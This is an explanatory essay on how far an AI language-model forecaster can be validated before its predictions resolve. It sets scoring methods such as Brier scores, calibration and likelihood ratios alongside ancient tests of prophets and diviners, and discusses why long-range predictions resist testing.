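# Can an AI Forecaster Be Validated Before Its Predictions Come True?

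## What is being claimed when an AI system speaks about the future?

An AI forecaster is an AI system that states what will happen or how probable it is. Most of those in public use are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and write replies to what users type. Weather services have used computers to make forecasts for decades, but they issue the same few kinds every day and can compare each one with the weather that followed. A language model, by contrast, will give a number for almost any question about the future, including new questions and ones that will stay open for thirty years. Validating an AI forecaster means finding good reasons to trust or ignore it before the events it predicts are due. People long ago faced the same difficulty with prophets, diviners and astrologers.

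The owner of a small furniture workshop reads that her government may put a duty on imported plywood. She asks a chatbot how likely the duty is to be in force by 1 March, and the answer is 90%. Her supplier will hold the current price on a year's stock until Friday. She could buy now and risk tying up money she needs elsewhere for a duty that never comes, or wait and pay more all year if it does. She has to decide weeks before the question resolves. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known under rules fixed in advance, and the test here is whether the duty is legally in force on 1 March.

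People do seem to ask language models questions like the workshop owner's. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) says that people increasingly use the models to support life decisions, many of which involve a forecast, such as the chance of a major life event, a natural disaster or an economic outcome. It gives no figure, and direct measurements of how often people act on such forecasts are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns information and advice. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found relatively high trust in information from language models, and regular users were more likely than others to trust it on every topic studied. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) draws on earlier research to describe users who often rely on a model's output and rarely check it systematically, partly because a confident tone makes the output look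 more competent than it is. Scientists face a similar problem, since *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports interest in using a model's predictions instead of a pilot study to choose which experiments to run. A user can look up whether a model's statement about the law is correct, but the workshop owner can't check her forecast against the outcome until March.

### Three claims in one number

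The 90% can carry three different claims, and arguments about whether to trust an AI forecaster often slide from one to another.

- **Truth:** this prediction is true, and the duty will be in force on 1 March.
- **Reliability:** this forecaster is reliable on questions of this kind.
- **Knowledge:** this source knows something that its audience does not.

Nobody can establish on Friday that the prediction is true, and waiting until March will not entirely settle the matter, because she was given a probability. If 1 March passes with no duty, that does not refute the 90%, since even when a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, one in ten of its 90% events will not happen. If the duty does come, the 90% looks good, but 60% or 99% would also have fitted the event. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Marking each forecast right or wrong makes things worse, because it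 discards the probability. As Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 0.55 and 0.95 are the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence.

Reliability and knowledge are claims about the forecaster, so evidence for them can exist before Friday. Other questions about trade policy have already resolved, and somebody may have kept the forecaster's answers to them. These are the only two of the three claims that anyone could validate in advance, and a forecaster can have one quality without the other. One who always quotes the past frequency of such duties may be quite reliable yet tell her nothing she could not find in a library. A customs clerk who sees draft decrees has real information, but if he announces every draft as a certainty and a third of them are never signed, he is a bad forecaster. She should still listen to him and allow for his overconfidence.

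It is awkward to say that a language model "knows" something. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the probabilities a model states may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs inside it. The claim to knowledge can still hold if it means only that the model's answers give the audience information about the event that they lack.

Someone who says that the workshop owner ought to act on the 90% now is claiming that the system has predictive authority, meaning that others should believe or act on its predictions before the outcome is known. That authority has to rest on reliability or knowledge, because nobody yet knows whether the particular prediction is true.

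### The intermediary

Scholars of religion call people who claim this kind of authority intermediaries. An intermediary is someone or something that passes on knowledge its audience cannot get directly. CDAMM's *Prophets and Prophecy* (2021), an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, defines prophecy in terms of *claims* to supernatural or inspired knowledge, which an authoritative "recipient, intermediary, or interpreter" transmits or interprets. The entry also covers secular uses of the word "prophet", such as for a person who predicts political events or global catastrophes from sociological or scientific data. The encyclopedia article *Prophecy* includes among intermediaries mediums, diviners, priests and shamans, who all see themselves as standing between the human and divine worlds. The article adds that the biblical prophets' experiences were private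 and no outsider could inspect them. Their societies still took a direct part in deciding who counted as a prophet, partly by comparing a newcomer's behaviour with that of earlier prophets the group accepted as genuine.

The word is useful because it describes a position and leaves open whether anything is at the far end. In *The Rule and its Exceptions*, Platvoet (1999) explains this reserve in the case of spirit possession, rituals in which believers take a person in trance to be the vehicle of a spirit. Scholars cannot investigate the spirit, so they can neither support nor reject the believers' claims. They study what an observer can witness and record: who goes into trance, how the others respond, and what the event means to them. This reserve about spirits should not be extended to everything a medium says. If a medium announces a flood by midsummer, anyone can write that down and wait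 to see whether it comes, which is roughly what one of the biblical tests of a prophet requires.

An AI system is an intermediary in this sense because its users cannot inspect what it draws on. The workshop owner sees her question and a number, but little or nothing of the text the model learned from, any instructions the company placed ahead of her question, or any web pages the system fetched. Even the date at which a model's information stops is uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff was October 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. The answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that the model's knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a good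 guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

Paleka and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model is repeating other people's forecasts, which is more awkward for the knowledge claim. Many questions about the future are on public prediction markets, where people bet on the answer and the price serves as a probability. Those prices may have been in a model's training data or search results. She cannot tell whether the 90% came from a hundred earlier trade disputes or from a market price she could have looked up herself in a minute.

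The comparison with diviners is limited because engineers with access to a model and its training data can examine both in ways that nobody could examine a vision. The model is therefore less opaque to them than to a customer who has only the finished product.

### Scoring a forecaster

Testing the reliability claim requires forecasts with known outcomes and a way to score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the workshop owner had asked about three events, and only the duty came about.

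| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference | Squared difference for a constant 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force by 1 March | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Largest customer cancels | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Central bank raises rates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| **Mean (Brier score)** | | | **0.18** | **0.22** |

Nearly all of the 0.18 comes from the confident miss on the customer. Whether 0.18 is good depends on what it is compared with. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The last column shows a baseline, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. This one always forecasts the overall frequency, one in three. If the frequency is *b*, its expected score is *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.22 for one third.

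How skilled a forecaster appears can depend heavily on the baseline. Li and colleagues tested six language models without web access on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions. On the later questions, four Claude models (made by Anthropic and since superseded) scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But always stating the overall frequency, whatever the question, scored about 0.216, which accounts for more than half of the models' apparent advantage. This baseline had some help, because Li and colleagues calculated the frequency from the same questions they were scoring, while a real user would have had to estimate it beforehand.

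A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a papal election in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred of those forecasts comes true, but gives no help in predicting who the next pope will be. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, because 20% of her 10% forecasts come true, but she has clearly told us more about who is likely to win.

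The Brier score agrees, and a standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues take from work by Murphy in 1973, makes it possible to see why:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Murphy calls the first two terms reliability and resolution. Uncertainty is again *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions, so it is the same for both forecasters: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The forecaster who gives everybody 1% has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so she scores 0.0099. For the one with front-runners, miscalibration adds about 0.0005 and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, so she scores about 0.0085. A report that an AI forecaster is "well calibrated" therefore does not by itself support the knowledge claim.

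The words "of this kind" are also an important part of the reliability claim. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test of 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions on events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who is clueless about the rare events and moderately good on the toss-ups scores about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. Someone insuring against earthquakes would still want the first forecaster. Real models also vary by subject. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on the same geopolitics questions. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so I would not read much into the gap between the two models, but an average over all subjects plainly leaves out a lot that matters to someone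 with a question about one of them.

A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the date its question resolves, and it determines when any evidence arrives. Fifty questions with a one-month horizon yield fifty results within a month, but fifty questions about 2056 yield none before that year. Until then, all of the forecaster's scores come from other questions with shorter horizons.

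### What one success is worth

On 1 March the duty is in force, and the workshop owner wonders how much more she should trust the system now. She can use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed outcome was under one forecaster's probabilities than under another's. The system gave the duty a 90% chance and a coin-flipper would have given it 50%, so the ratio is 90 divided by 50, or 1.8.

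Suppose she began with a 10% belief that the system had skill, meaning that its probabilities were right, and a 90% belief that it was no better than the coin-flipper, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.8 gives 1.8 to 9, or 1 to 5, so her belief in the system's skill rises to about 17%. If the duty had not arrived, the ratio would have been 10 divided by 50, or 0.2, and her belief would have fallen to about 2%. A single success for a bold forecast raises her belief only a little, while a single failure lowers it by a larger factor but doesn't rule out skill.

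The likelihood ratio also depends on which forecaster the system is compared with. Suppose nine in ten duties that get this far in the legislative process come into force. A clerk who reads that figure off a table would also have answered 90%, so the likelihood ratio between the system and the clerk is exactly 1. When the duty comes into force, that gives no reason to think the system's answer contained any information beyond the table.

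## How did ancient societies test their prophets?

In the ancient Near East, a king might go to war because of a prophet's message from a god. Other specialists used learned rules to interpret signs. Haruspices, for instance, read the entrails of sacrificed animals, a practice called extispicy. Like the workshop owner, people who consulted prophets and diviners had to decide whether to trust a prediction before they knew the outcome, often with an army at stake. Evidence of how they tested these predictions survives in laws, letters, royal texts and stories. Some waited for the predicted event, while others looked for evidence they could get sooner.

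### Waiting for the outcome

The simplest test is in Deuteronomy, the fifth book of the Hebrew Bible. Moses tells the Israelites that God will send them another prophet, whom they must obey, and then explains how to recognise a message that God did not send. If a prophet speaks in God's name and what he predicts does not happen, the message was not God's and the people need not fear him (Deuteronomy 18:21–22). This test relies only on the outcome, so people cannot apply it until the predicted event is due. The penalty for false prophecy was death, which may have deterred impostors but did not help people who had already gone to war because a prophet promised victory.

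Under this rule, a failed prediction exposes a false prophet, but it does not follow that a fulfilled one identifies a true prophet. In a note, *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, an annotated edition of part of a medieval law code, nevertheless infers from the verse that fulfilled prophecies verify a prophet's status.

Five chapters earlier, Moses describes a case where that inference would be disastrous. A prophet or dreamer announces a sign, the sign takes place, and he then urges the people to follow other gods. They must refuse to listen and put him to death (Deuteronomy 13:1–5, or 13:2–6 in Hebrew Bibles). The people judge him by comparing the content of his message with a law they already accept. They can reach a verdict as soon as he has spoken, and no successful prediction can overturn it.

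*False Prophets*, a study guide from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college, collects several explanations for why a false prophet's sign would come true. Rabbi Yossi the Galilean thought that God lets such signs succeed to test the people's loyalty. Rabbi Akiva rejected this and held that the man had been a true prophet when he gave the sign and had turned false later. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century commentator, suggested that a few people can foresee events without knowing where the ability comes from.

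These answers are useful even to readers who don't share the theology, because each describes a way a good record can mislead. Someone may have arranged the successes, or the source may have changed since it made those predictions. In Nachmanides' case, which is the subtlest, the seer really does know the future, but his listeners would still be wrong to trust him about whom to worship.

### Jeremiah against Hananiah

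In Jeremiah 28, two men make contradictory predictions in the name of the same God. Babylon has already taken vessels from the Jerusalem temple, along with many captives. Hananiah announces that God will break Babylon's power and return the vessels and captives within two years, while Jeremiah has been predicting defeat and exile. The Deuteronomy 18 test will eventually settle who is right, but the people have to decide now whether to submit to Babylon or resist.

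Jeremiah replies that he hopes Hananiah is right. He then points out that earlier prophets foretold war, disaster and plague, and that people will recognise a prophet of peace as sent by God when his word comes true (Jeremiah 28:8–9). Until then, the burden of proof is on Hananiah.

This can be read as an argument from a baseline. If earlier prophets mostly foretold disaster, a prophet who promises peace departs from the pattern and needs more evidence. In an essay published by The Rabbi Sacks Legacy, the late British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks gives a different explanation. God may relent when people repent, as he did when he spared Nineveh after Jonah announced its destruction, but he never takes back a promise of good. So only a failed prophecy of peace shows that the prophet was false. Sacks adds that Hananiah was telling people what they wanted to hear.

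The weak point is the claim that God never withdraws a promise. *Distinguishing Between True and False Prophets*, a guide to the biblical passages, notes that elsewhere in the same book (Jeremiah 18), God can reverse good decrees as well as bad ones. If so, Hananiah could also have excused a failed prophecy of peace by saying that the people had sinned.

Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, saw this difficulty. According to the notes in *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, he answered that God may let a private promise to an individual lapse but always keeps a promise that a prophet has proclaimed in public. Otherwise people could not test prophets, since any prophet could blame a failure on the audience's sins. The argument infers that a test exists from the need for one, so it will persuade only those who already believe that God wants prophets to be testable. It also leaves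 a gap, which Sacks acknowledges, because anybody can foretell calamity without risking his reputation.

### Rambam's procedure

The biblical passages leave a lot open, such as how many predictions are enough and whether a small mistake matters. Rambam turned them into something close to a procedure in *Yesodei HaTorah* ("Foundations of the Torah"), part of his law code, the Mishneh Torah.

1. The candidate must already have a reputation for wisdom and good conduct. A sign from anyone else counts for nothing.
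2. He must leave the commandments as they are. A claim that God has permanently changed one marks him as false, whatever signs he gives.
3. He need not perform a miracle. The people ask him to predict something and wait to see whether it happens.
4. Every detail must come true. One small error makes him a false prophet, except that a predicted disaster may fail to arrive without counting against him.
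5. The people must test him many times.
6. Once he has passed, they must stop. If he then vouches for another prophet, they accept the newcomer without a trial, as the Israelites accepted Joshua on Moses' word.

Rambam uses the fourth rule to tell a prophet from a diviner. Diviners also predict the future, he writes, and some of what they say comes true. He compares their words to chaff with a little wheat mixed in, and a prophet's words to pure wheat. He wants repeated trials because either could be right once. In another work, he advises suspending judgment even after one or two fulfilled prophecies. According to the notes, the *Turei Even* sets the number at three.

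Three trials are too few to rule out luck. If each prediction has an even chance of coming true, a guesser passes three trials one time in eight, but ten trials only about one time in a thousand. The ban on errors can also reject good forecasters. Someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten trials, and Rambam would then put him with the diviners. That rule makes sense for finding someone who speaks for an all-knowing God, but it would be a poor way to choose a weather forecaster.

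In Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments 64*, an online translation of his list of commandments, Rambam forbids people to test a prophet's promises and warnings out of doubt once they have established that he is genuine. He treats this as testing God. People can still watch for the danger that worried Akiva, a true prophet who turns false, but they look for it in the prophet's behaviour instead of his predictions. According to the notes, people would have room to doubt a prophet who strayed from the required way of life.

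Rambam did not think these tests produced certainty. He says that a man may give a sign and still not be a prophet. The people follow him anyway, just as a court decides a case on the word of two eligible witnesses who might be lying. The tests establish when the people are obliged to act, and Rambam accepts that they will sometimes act on a falsehood.

### Signs that come sooner

People who hear a prophecy about the distant future won't live to see whether it comes true, so some prophets added a second prediction that could be checked sooner. In 1 Samuel 2, an unnamed man of God tells Eli, the priest at Shiloh, that his family will lose its standing and its men will die young. Because this would take generations to check, he also predicts, as a sign, that Eli's two sons, Hophni and Phinehas, will die on the same day (1 Samuel 2:34). Two chapters later, both are killed in a battle against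 the Philistines.

Whether the near-term prediction comes true is supposed to be evidence about whether the distant one will. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the sign was. Two deaths on one day were less of a coincidence than they sound, because the brothers served together. They went into the same battle with the ark, Israel's most sacred object, and a single defeat could easily kill both.

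Jeremiah's sign was better in this respect. He told Hananiah in the fifth month that Hananiah would die within the year, and Hananiah died in the seventh (Jeremiah 28:16–17). The sign was therefore settled in about two months, while Hananiah's own prophecy still had most of its two years to run. Suppose a man in Hananiah's position had a 5% chance of dying in the rest of the year, and that a true prophet would have foreseen his death with certainty. The likelihood ratio is then 100/5, or 20. Someone who had given Jeremiah a 10% chance of being a true prophet would now give him about 69%. The workshop owner, who also started at 10%, reached only 17% after the plywood duty.

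Jeremiah correctly predicted a death, but the question was about Babylon. His success supports his prediction about Babylon only if both predictions came from the same source and that source is reliable about empires as well as lifespans. His listeners could assume this because they were asking whether God had sent him.

The notes in *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10* retell a story about this sign from the Jerusalem Talmud, a rabbinic compilation of late antiquity. Before dying on the last day of the year, Hananiah ordered his sons to hide his death for one more day so that Jeremiah's prediction would seem to have failed. The story shows how whoever controls the report of an outcome can spoil a test. It is also hard to reconcile with Rambam's rules. Hananiah's trick makes sense only if a failed prediction of death would have discredited Jeremiah, and on Rambam's view it would not have, since God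 might have shown mercy.

Elijah's test involved no prediction. On Mount Carmel, he and the 450 prophets of the god Baal prepared one bull per side, and each side asked its own god to set the offering alight (1 Kings 18). The comparison was well designed, since both sides had the same task, his opponents chose their bull first, and the crowd saw the result the same day. But it measured a god's power to send fire rather than a prophet's ability to predict. *False Prophets* notes that even this did not secure the people's trust for long.

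### Facts the tester already knows

A tester can check a prophet without waiting for a prediction to come true by asking about something the tester already knows. The best-known case is in Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BCE (*Histories* 1.46–49). Croesus, king of Lydia, wanted advice about war with Persia and did not know which oracle to trust. He sent messengers to seven oracles and told them to ask, on the hundredth day after their departure, what he was doing at that moment. That day, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi described the smell of tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze, which convinced Croesus. He also accepted the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could not find out what it had answered.

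Croesus chose the dish after the messengers had left, so they could not leak it, and he chose one that hardly anyone would guess. Delphi was therefore very unlikely to get it right by guessing. But the test was about the present, and Croesus wanted to know about a war that had not begun. Delphi's success showed, at most, that the priestess had some way of knowing what was happening in a distant palace. When he asked about the war, she told him that he would destroy a great empire, and the empire that fell was his own.

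Nebuchadnezzar, king of Babylon, sets a harder test in Daniel 2. He has had a disturbing dream and wants his wise men to interpret it, but refuses to tell them what it was. If they can tell him the dream, he says, he will know that they can interpret it (Daniel 2:9). They protest that no human being could do this, and he orders their execution. Daniel then describes the dream, a statue of four metals with feet of iron and clay, and explains it as a succession of kingdoms. The king cannot check this interpretation, but he believes it because Daniel described the dream correctly.

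Testing a prophet on a hidden fact gives good evidence only if the prophet has no ordinary way of working it out. Keeping the fact in the tester's own head ought to rule out spies, but the prophet may still be able to infer it. According to a review of the philosopher Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*, the future emperor Tiberius tested astrologers on Rhodes, and those who failed could be thrown off a cliff. When he asked the astrologer Thrasyllus to read his own prospects, Thrasyllus replied that he was in grave danger, and Tiberius kept him on. The answer was correct, but anyone who knew what had happened to the earlier astrologers could have given it without astrology.

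These stories are evidence of what their tellers and audiences thought a convincing test would look like, but they don't prove that anyone passed one. Herodotus wrote roughly a century after Croesus, and scholars have serious doubts about when the book of Daniel was written, especially its eleventh chapter.

### A second opinion

In the eighteenth century BCE, the royal court at Mari, a city on the middle Euphrates, regularly tested prophecies by divination. Officials and royal women wrote to King Zimri-Lim to report what prophets had said in the temples, often enclosing a lock of the prophet's hair and a piece of fringe ("hem" in older translations) from the prophet's garment. These stood in for the prophet while a haruspex examined a sacrificed animal to find out whether the message was authentic. In one letter, an official named Bahdi-Lim forwards a prophetess's hair and fringe with a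 tablet containing her complete report.

This test checked a prophecy against a second method, and the king could have the result before he acted. The Mari court may have needed the check because a message could pass through several people on its way to the king, and any of them could get it wrong, not necessarily because it distrusted its prophets. *Water beneath Straw* (Sasson, 1995) examines one oracle from the god Dagan that three different people reported to Zimri-Lim. Their versions share a proverb about water running beneath straw but otherwise differ. The proverb was a warning against a peace with the city of Eshnunna, which Zimri-Lim made anyway.

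Checking a prophecy by a second method helps only if that method provides information of its own. If reading entrails was no more accurate than tossing a coin, a favourable result gave the king no better reason to believe the prophecy, though it probably made him more confident. Prophets encouraged Zimri-Lim in his war with Hammurabi of Babylon, which ended with the destruction of Mari.

Sennacherib, king of Assyria from 704 to 681 BCE, worried that his diviners would collude. His father Sargon had died in enemy territory and never received a proper burial, and in a text that modern scholars call "The Sin of Sargon", Sennacherib wants to know what his father had done to deserve it. He gathers his haruspices, who read the entrails of sacrificed animals, divides them into three or four groups so that they cannot approach or speak to one another, and questions them separately. The tablet is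 broken, and modern editors supplied some of the wording, including the number of groups. *The Early Iron Age Revival of State V* (2018), a blog post, reproduces a translation, and Novotny's *I Did Not Alter the Site Where That Temple Stood* cites a scholarly edition that Tadmor, Landsberger and Parpola published in 1989.

Sennacherib asked about a sin in the past, so no future event would reveal whether the haruspices were right. He could only check whether they agreed, and their agreement meant more if they had been unable to arrange it. Separating them would not have protected him from an error they had all learned from the same teachers. The text shows that people understood separating diviners as a safeguard, but because it is a king's account of his own prudence, it is weaker evidence that Sennacherib actually did it.

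### Prophets and AI systems

Carissa Véliz, who teaches at Oxford, compares AI with prophecy in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* (2026), the book presents forecasts from ancient oracles to modern algorithms as tools that shape the future and are rarely neutral descriptions of it. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) applies this idea to technology executives who make alarming forecasts about AI. She says we should ask who is making the prediction, who benefits if people believe it, and what data it rests on. She thinks most predictions contain "veiled orders".

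Reviewers have questioned how far the comparison holds. El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026) calls the comparison of ancient oracles to Silicon Valley engineers ambitious and debatable. Its reviewer thinks the riskiest claim is that science-based tools make no fundamental difference, and observes that Véliz cares more about the politics of ancient prophecy than about whether it worked. The reviewer who told the Thrasyllus story is more sympathetic but still calls prediction indispensable in areas such as epidemics and hospital admissions.

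El Español's objection is the important one for someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast. Véliz's questions are very useful because the workshop owner can ask them on Friday. A forecaster's interests are evidence, and Jeremiah's listeners should have noticed how welcome Hananiah's message was. But a company that sells umbrellas might still run an excellent weather service. Finding out would require comparing its forecasts with the weather, and Véliz is least interested in whether predictions worked.

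That is also where AI systems differ most from prophets. Rambam's judges had perhaps a handful of predictions spread over years, while Li and colleagues had thousands of resolved questions for each of their models. A tester can also ask an AI system the same question again in a fresh session, where it can't see its earlier answer unless the product stores it. Sennacherib needed separate rooms and trustworthy guards to get something similar. However, running one model several times is more like asking one haruspex repeatedly than asking several haruspices.

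Probabilities also change the standard. Nobody can apply the test in Deuteronomy 18 to a 90% forecast, because a single miss doesn't prove the forecast wrong. By Rambam's rules, every AI forecaster is a diviner, since only some of its predictions come true. The workshop owner would be quite happy with a good diviner if she knew roughly how often it was right.

She cannot rely on the sender of a forecast as the Israelites could. Once they were satisfied that God had sent a prophet, they could trust him on untested matters, including events centuries away, because the knowledge was God's. That is why one death was enough to support Jeremiah's word about Babylon, and why Joshua needed no trial. The company behind a chatbot does not know whether the duty on plywood will be in force on 1 March. It may also replace the model under the same product name, and the new model would then have to build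 its own record.

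## What makes a long-range prediction impossible to test?

On 1 March the workshop owner can add one more result to the chatbot's record. If she also asks it how likely AI is to transform medicine, it will probably give her a number for that too, but nobody will ever be able to score it, because the question doesn't say what would count as transforming medicine or when to check. Long-range predictions often can't be tested because their wording is loose or they have no date. Others start out clear, but their defenders change the terms after the date has passed. Some stay clear but can't be checked until everyone who needed the answer has died.

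### Wording that fits more than one outcome

The classic example of an untestable prediction is the one that sent Croesus to war. In Herodotus's *Histories* (translated 1920), the oracles of Delphi and Amphiaraus both told Croesus that if he sent an army against the Persians, he would destroy a great empire. He took this to mean Persia. When he complained after his defeat, the oracle at Delphi replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant.

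The prophecy may have been less ambiguous than its reputation suggests. Both oracles also advised Croesus to find the most powerful Greeks and make them his allies. Arieti, in *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, argues that the prophecy and the advice together unambiguously predict the fall of Persia. On that reading, Delphi was simply wrong and afterwards defended only the half of its answer that had come true.

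On its own, the oracle's prediction that a great empire would fall could still have failed, because the war might have ended in a draw. But its success was very weak evidence that the oracle could see the future. Suppose the war had an 80% chance of destroying one of the two kingdoms. A true seer would have been certain of that outcome, so the likelihood ratio between a seer and someone who knew only the odds is 100/80, or 1.25. If the oracle had named Persia, and Persia had a 40% chance of falling, a correct prediction would have had a likelihood ratio of 100/40, or 2.5.

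A whole theory, like an oracle's prophecy, can be made to fit any outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper once described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once. When Popper (1962) asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that Adler had counted each earlier case as a confirmation merely because he could interpret it in the light of his theory, which he could have done with any case. Anyone who saves a chatbot's vaguer predictions and decides later which ones came true is likely to collect confirmations in the same way.

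### Changing the prediction afterwards

William Miller, a Baptist preacher in rural New York, told his followers that Christ would return between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. He had read the 2,300 days in Daniel 8:14 as years and counted them from a Persian decree of 457 BCE. When that period ended, he briefly adopted 18 April 1844. Samuel Snow, one of his followers, then calculated a third date, 22 October 1844, and its failure became known as the Great Disappointment.

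A prediction can still be tested after its date is moved, as long as each missed date counts as a failure. The Millerites' three dates were all clear predictions that could fail, and all three did. The series becomes untestable when supporters treat it as a single prediction that is still pending. Miller admitted his error after the April date, but he wrote that he still believed the day of the Lord was near, which set no deadline by which the prediction could fail.

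Many Millerites gave up after October, and some chose new dates in 1845. A group around Hiram Edson kept the date of 22 October but changed the event. They decided that the sanctuary Daniel said would be cleansed was in heaven, and that Christ had begun his work there on the predicted day. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. Nobody on earth can observe the heavenly sanctuary, so no later observation could show that the revised prediction was wrong.

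According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that Marxism had begun as a scientific theory with real predictions, and he accused its supporters of rescuing it with extra assumptions when those predictions failed. He wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

But scientists also rescue theories, and sometimes they are right to do so. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, and calculated where that planet should be. Galle looked there and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that astronomers would not have abandoned Newton's theory if Galle had found nothing. They could have said that the atmosphere or an asteroid belt was hiding the planet.

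Lakatos was right that one failure is rarely enough to reject a theory, so it would be too strict to dismiss every forecaster who explains a miss. A more useful test is whether the explanation leads to a new prediction that could also fail. Adams and Le Verrier made such a prediction when they told astronomers where to look for a new planet. Edson's group explained its miss without making one.

### A condition nobody had mentioned

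Some defenders keep the predicted date and event but add a condition. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. No saucers came. Early on the 21st she received a new message, which said that the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light. Rambam, by contrast, wrote his exception for predicted disasters into his rules before any trial began.

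The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had joined Martin's group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the failure had made committed members hold on to their beliefs and recruit harder than before. The book became a standard account of how believers respond to failed prophecies.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, based on Festinger's newly unsealed papers, that the account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before December and broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up. Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", also contributed to the excuse. He mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and left the house, then came back and announced that his doubts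 had gone. She wrote the message about the light only after that.

Kelly's evidence is strongest on the early recruiting and on Riecken's interference, because the researchers' own notes describe both. The members' later private beliefs are harder to establish. Kelly accepts that the members kept their belief for at least a few days and found no record that Martin's two leading followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever formally recanted. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the group's break-up on the leaders' legal troubles. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report in which some people doubt that Kelly has completely overturned the older view.

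If Kelly is right, Martin's excuse did not work for long, and she lost most of her authority because she had made a plain prediction with a date. He suggests that people came to think otherwise because scholars who look back at failed prophecies find the groups that survived more easily than those that vanished.

### Popper on prophecy

Popper had another objection to large predictions about history, which applies even when their wording is clear. He distinguished conditional scientific predictions, which have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take ...", from unconditional prophecies that Y will take place. An example of a conditional prediction is that if someone heats water to 100°C at sea level, it will boil.

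According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that astronomers can successfully prophesy eclipses because they combine conditional laws with facts about the present state of the solar system. He thought this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Because the solar system comes close to meeting these conditions and modern society is nothing like it, he thought success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

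Karl Popper made two arguments against long-range historical prediction. The first is that people who extend a past trend into the future are treating it as a law, but a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. The second is that history depends on what people discover, and nobody can scientifically predict today what they will know only later.

The argument about discoveries is convincing against anyone who claims to foresee a particular discovery in detail. It is weaker against someone who gives a 60% chance that regulators will approve some new drug for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, because she doesn't need to know how the drug will work. Popper was attacking people who claimed to derive the future from laws of history. A well-calibrated forecaster doesn't need such laws, though Popper's reasons for doubt grow stronger the further ahead she predicts.

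His distinction also does not separate testable predictions from untestable ones. "There will be a socialist revolution in Britain by 1900" is a prophecy in his sense, and by 1901 anyone could see that it had failed. Conditional predictions about history can be harder to test, because we can't set up the condition again the way a chemist can heat another pan of water. The oracle told Croesus that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. If he had stayed at home, nobody would have found out whether the prediction was true.

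### Confirming and refuting

A prediction with no deadline can be settled in only one direction. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, use the example of the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan refutes but no finite number of white swans can verify. Similarly, "this will never happen" is refuted if the event occurs, but no finite number of uneventful days can verify it. The event would confirm "this will happen some day", which no amount of waiting could refute.

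| Prediction | Can events confirm it? | Can events refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators will approve a cure for Alzheimer's some day | Yes | No |
| They will never approve one | No | Yes |
| They will approve one by the end of 2040 | Yes | Yes |
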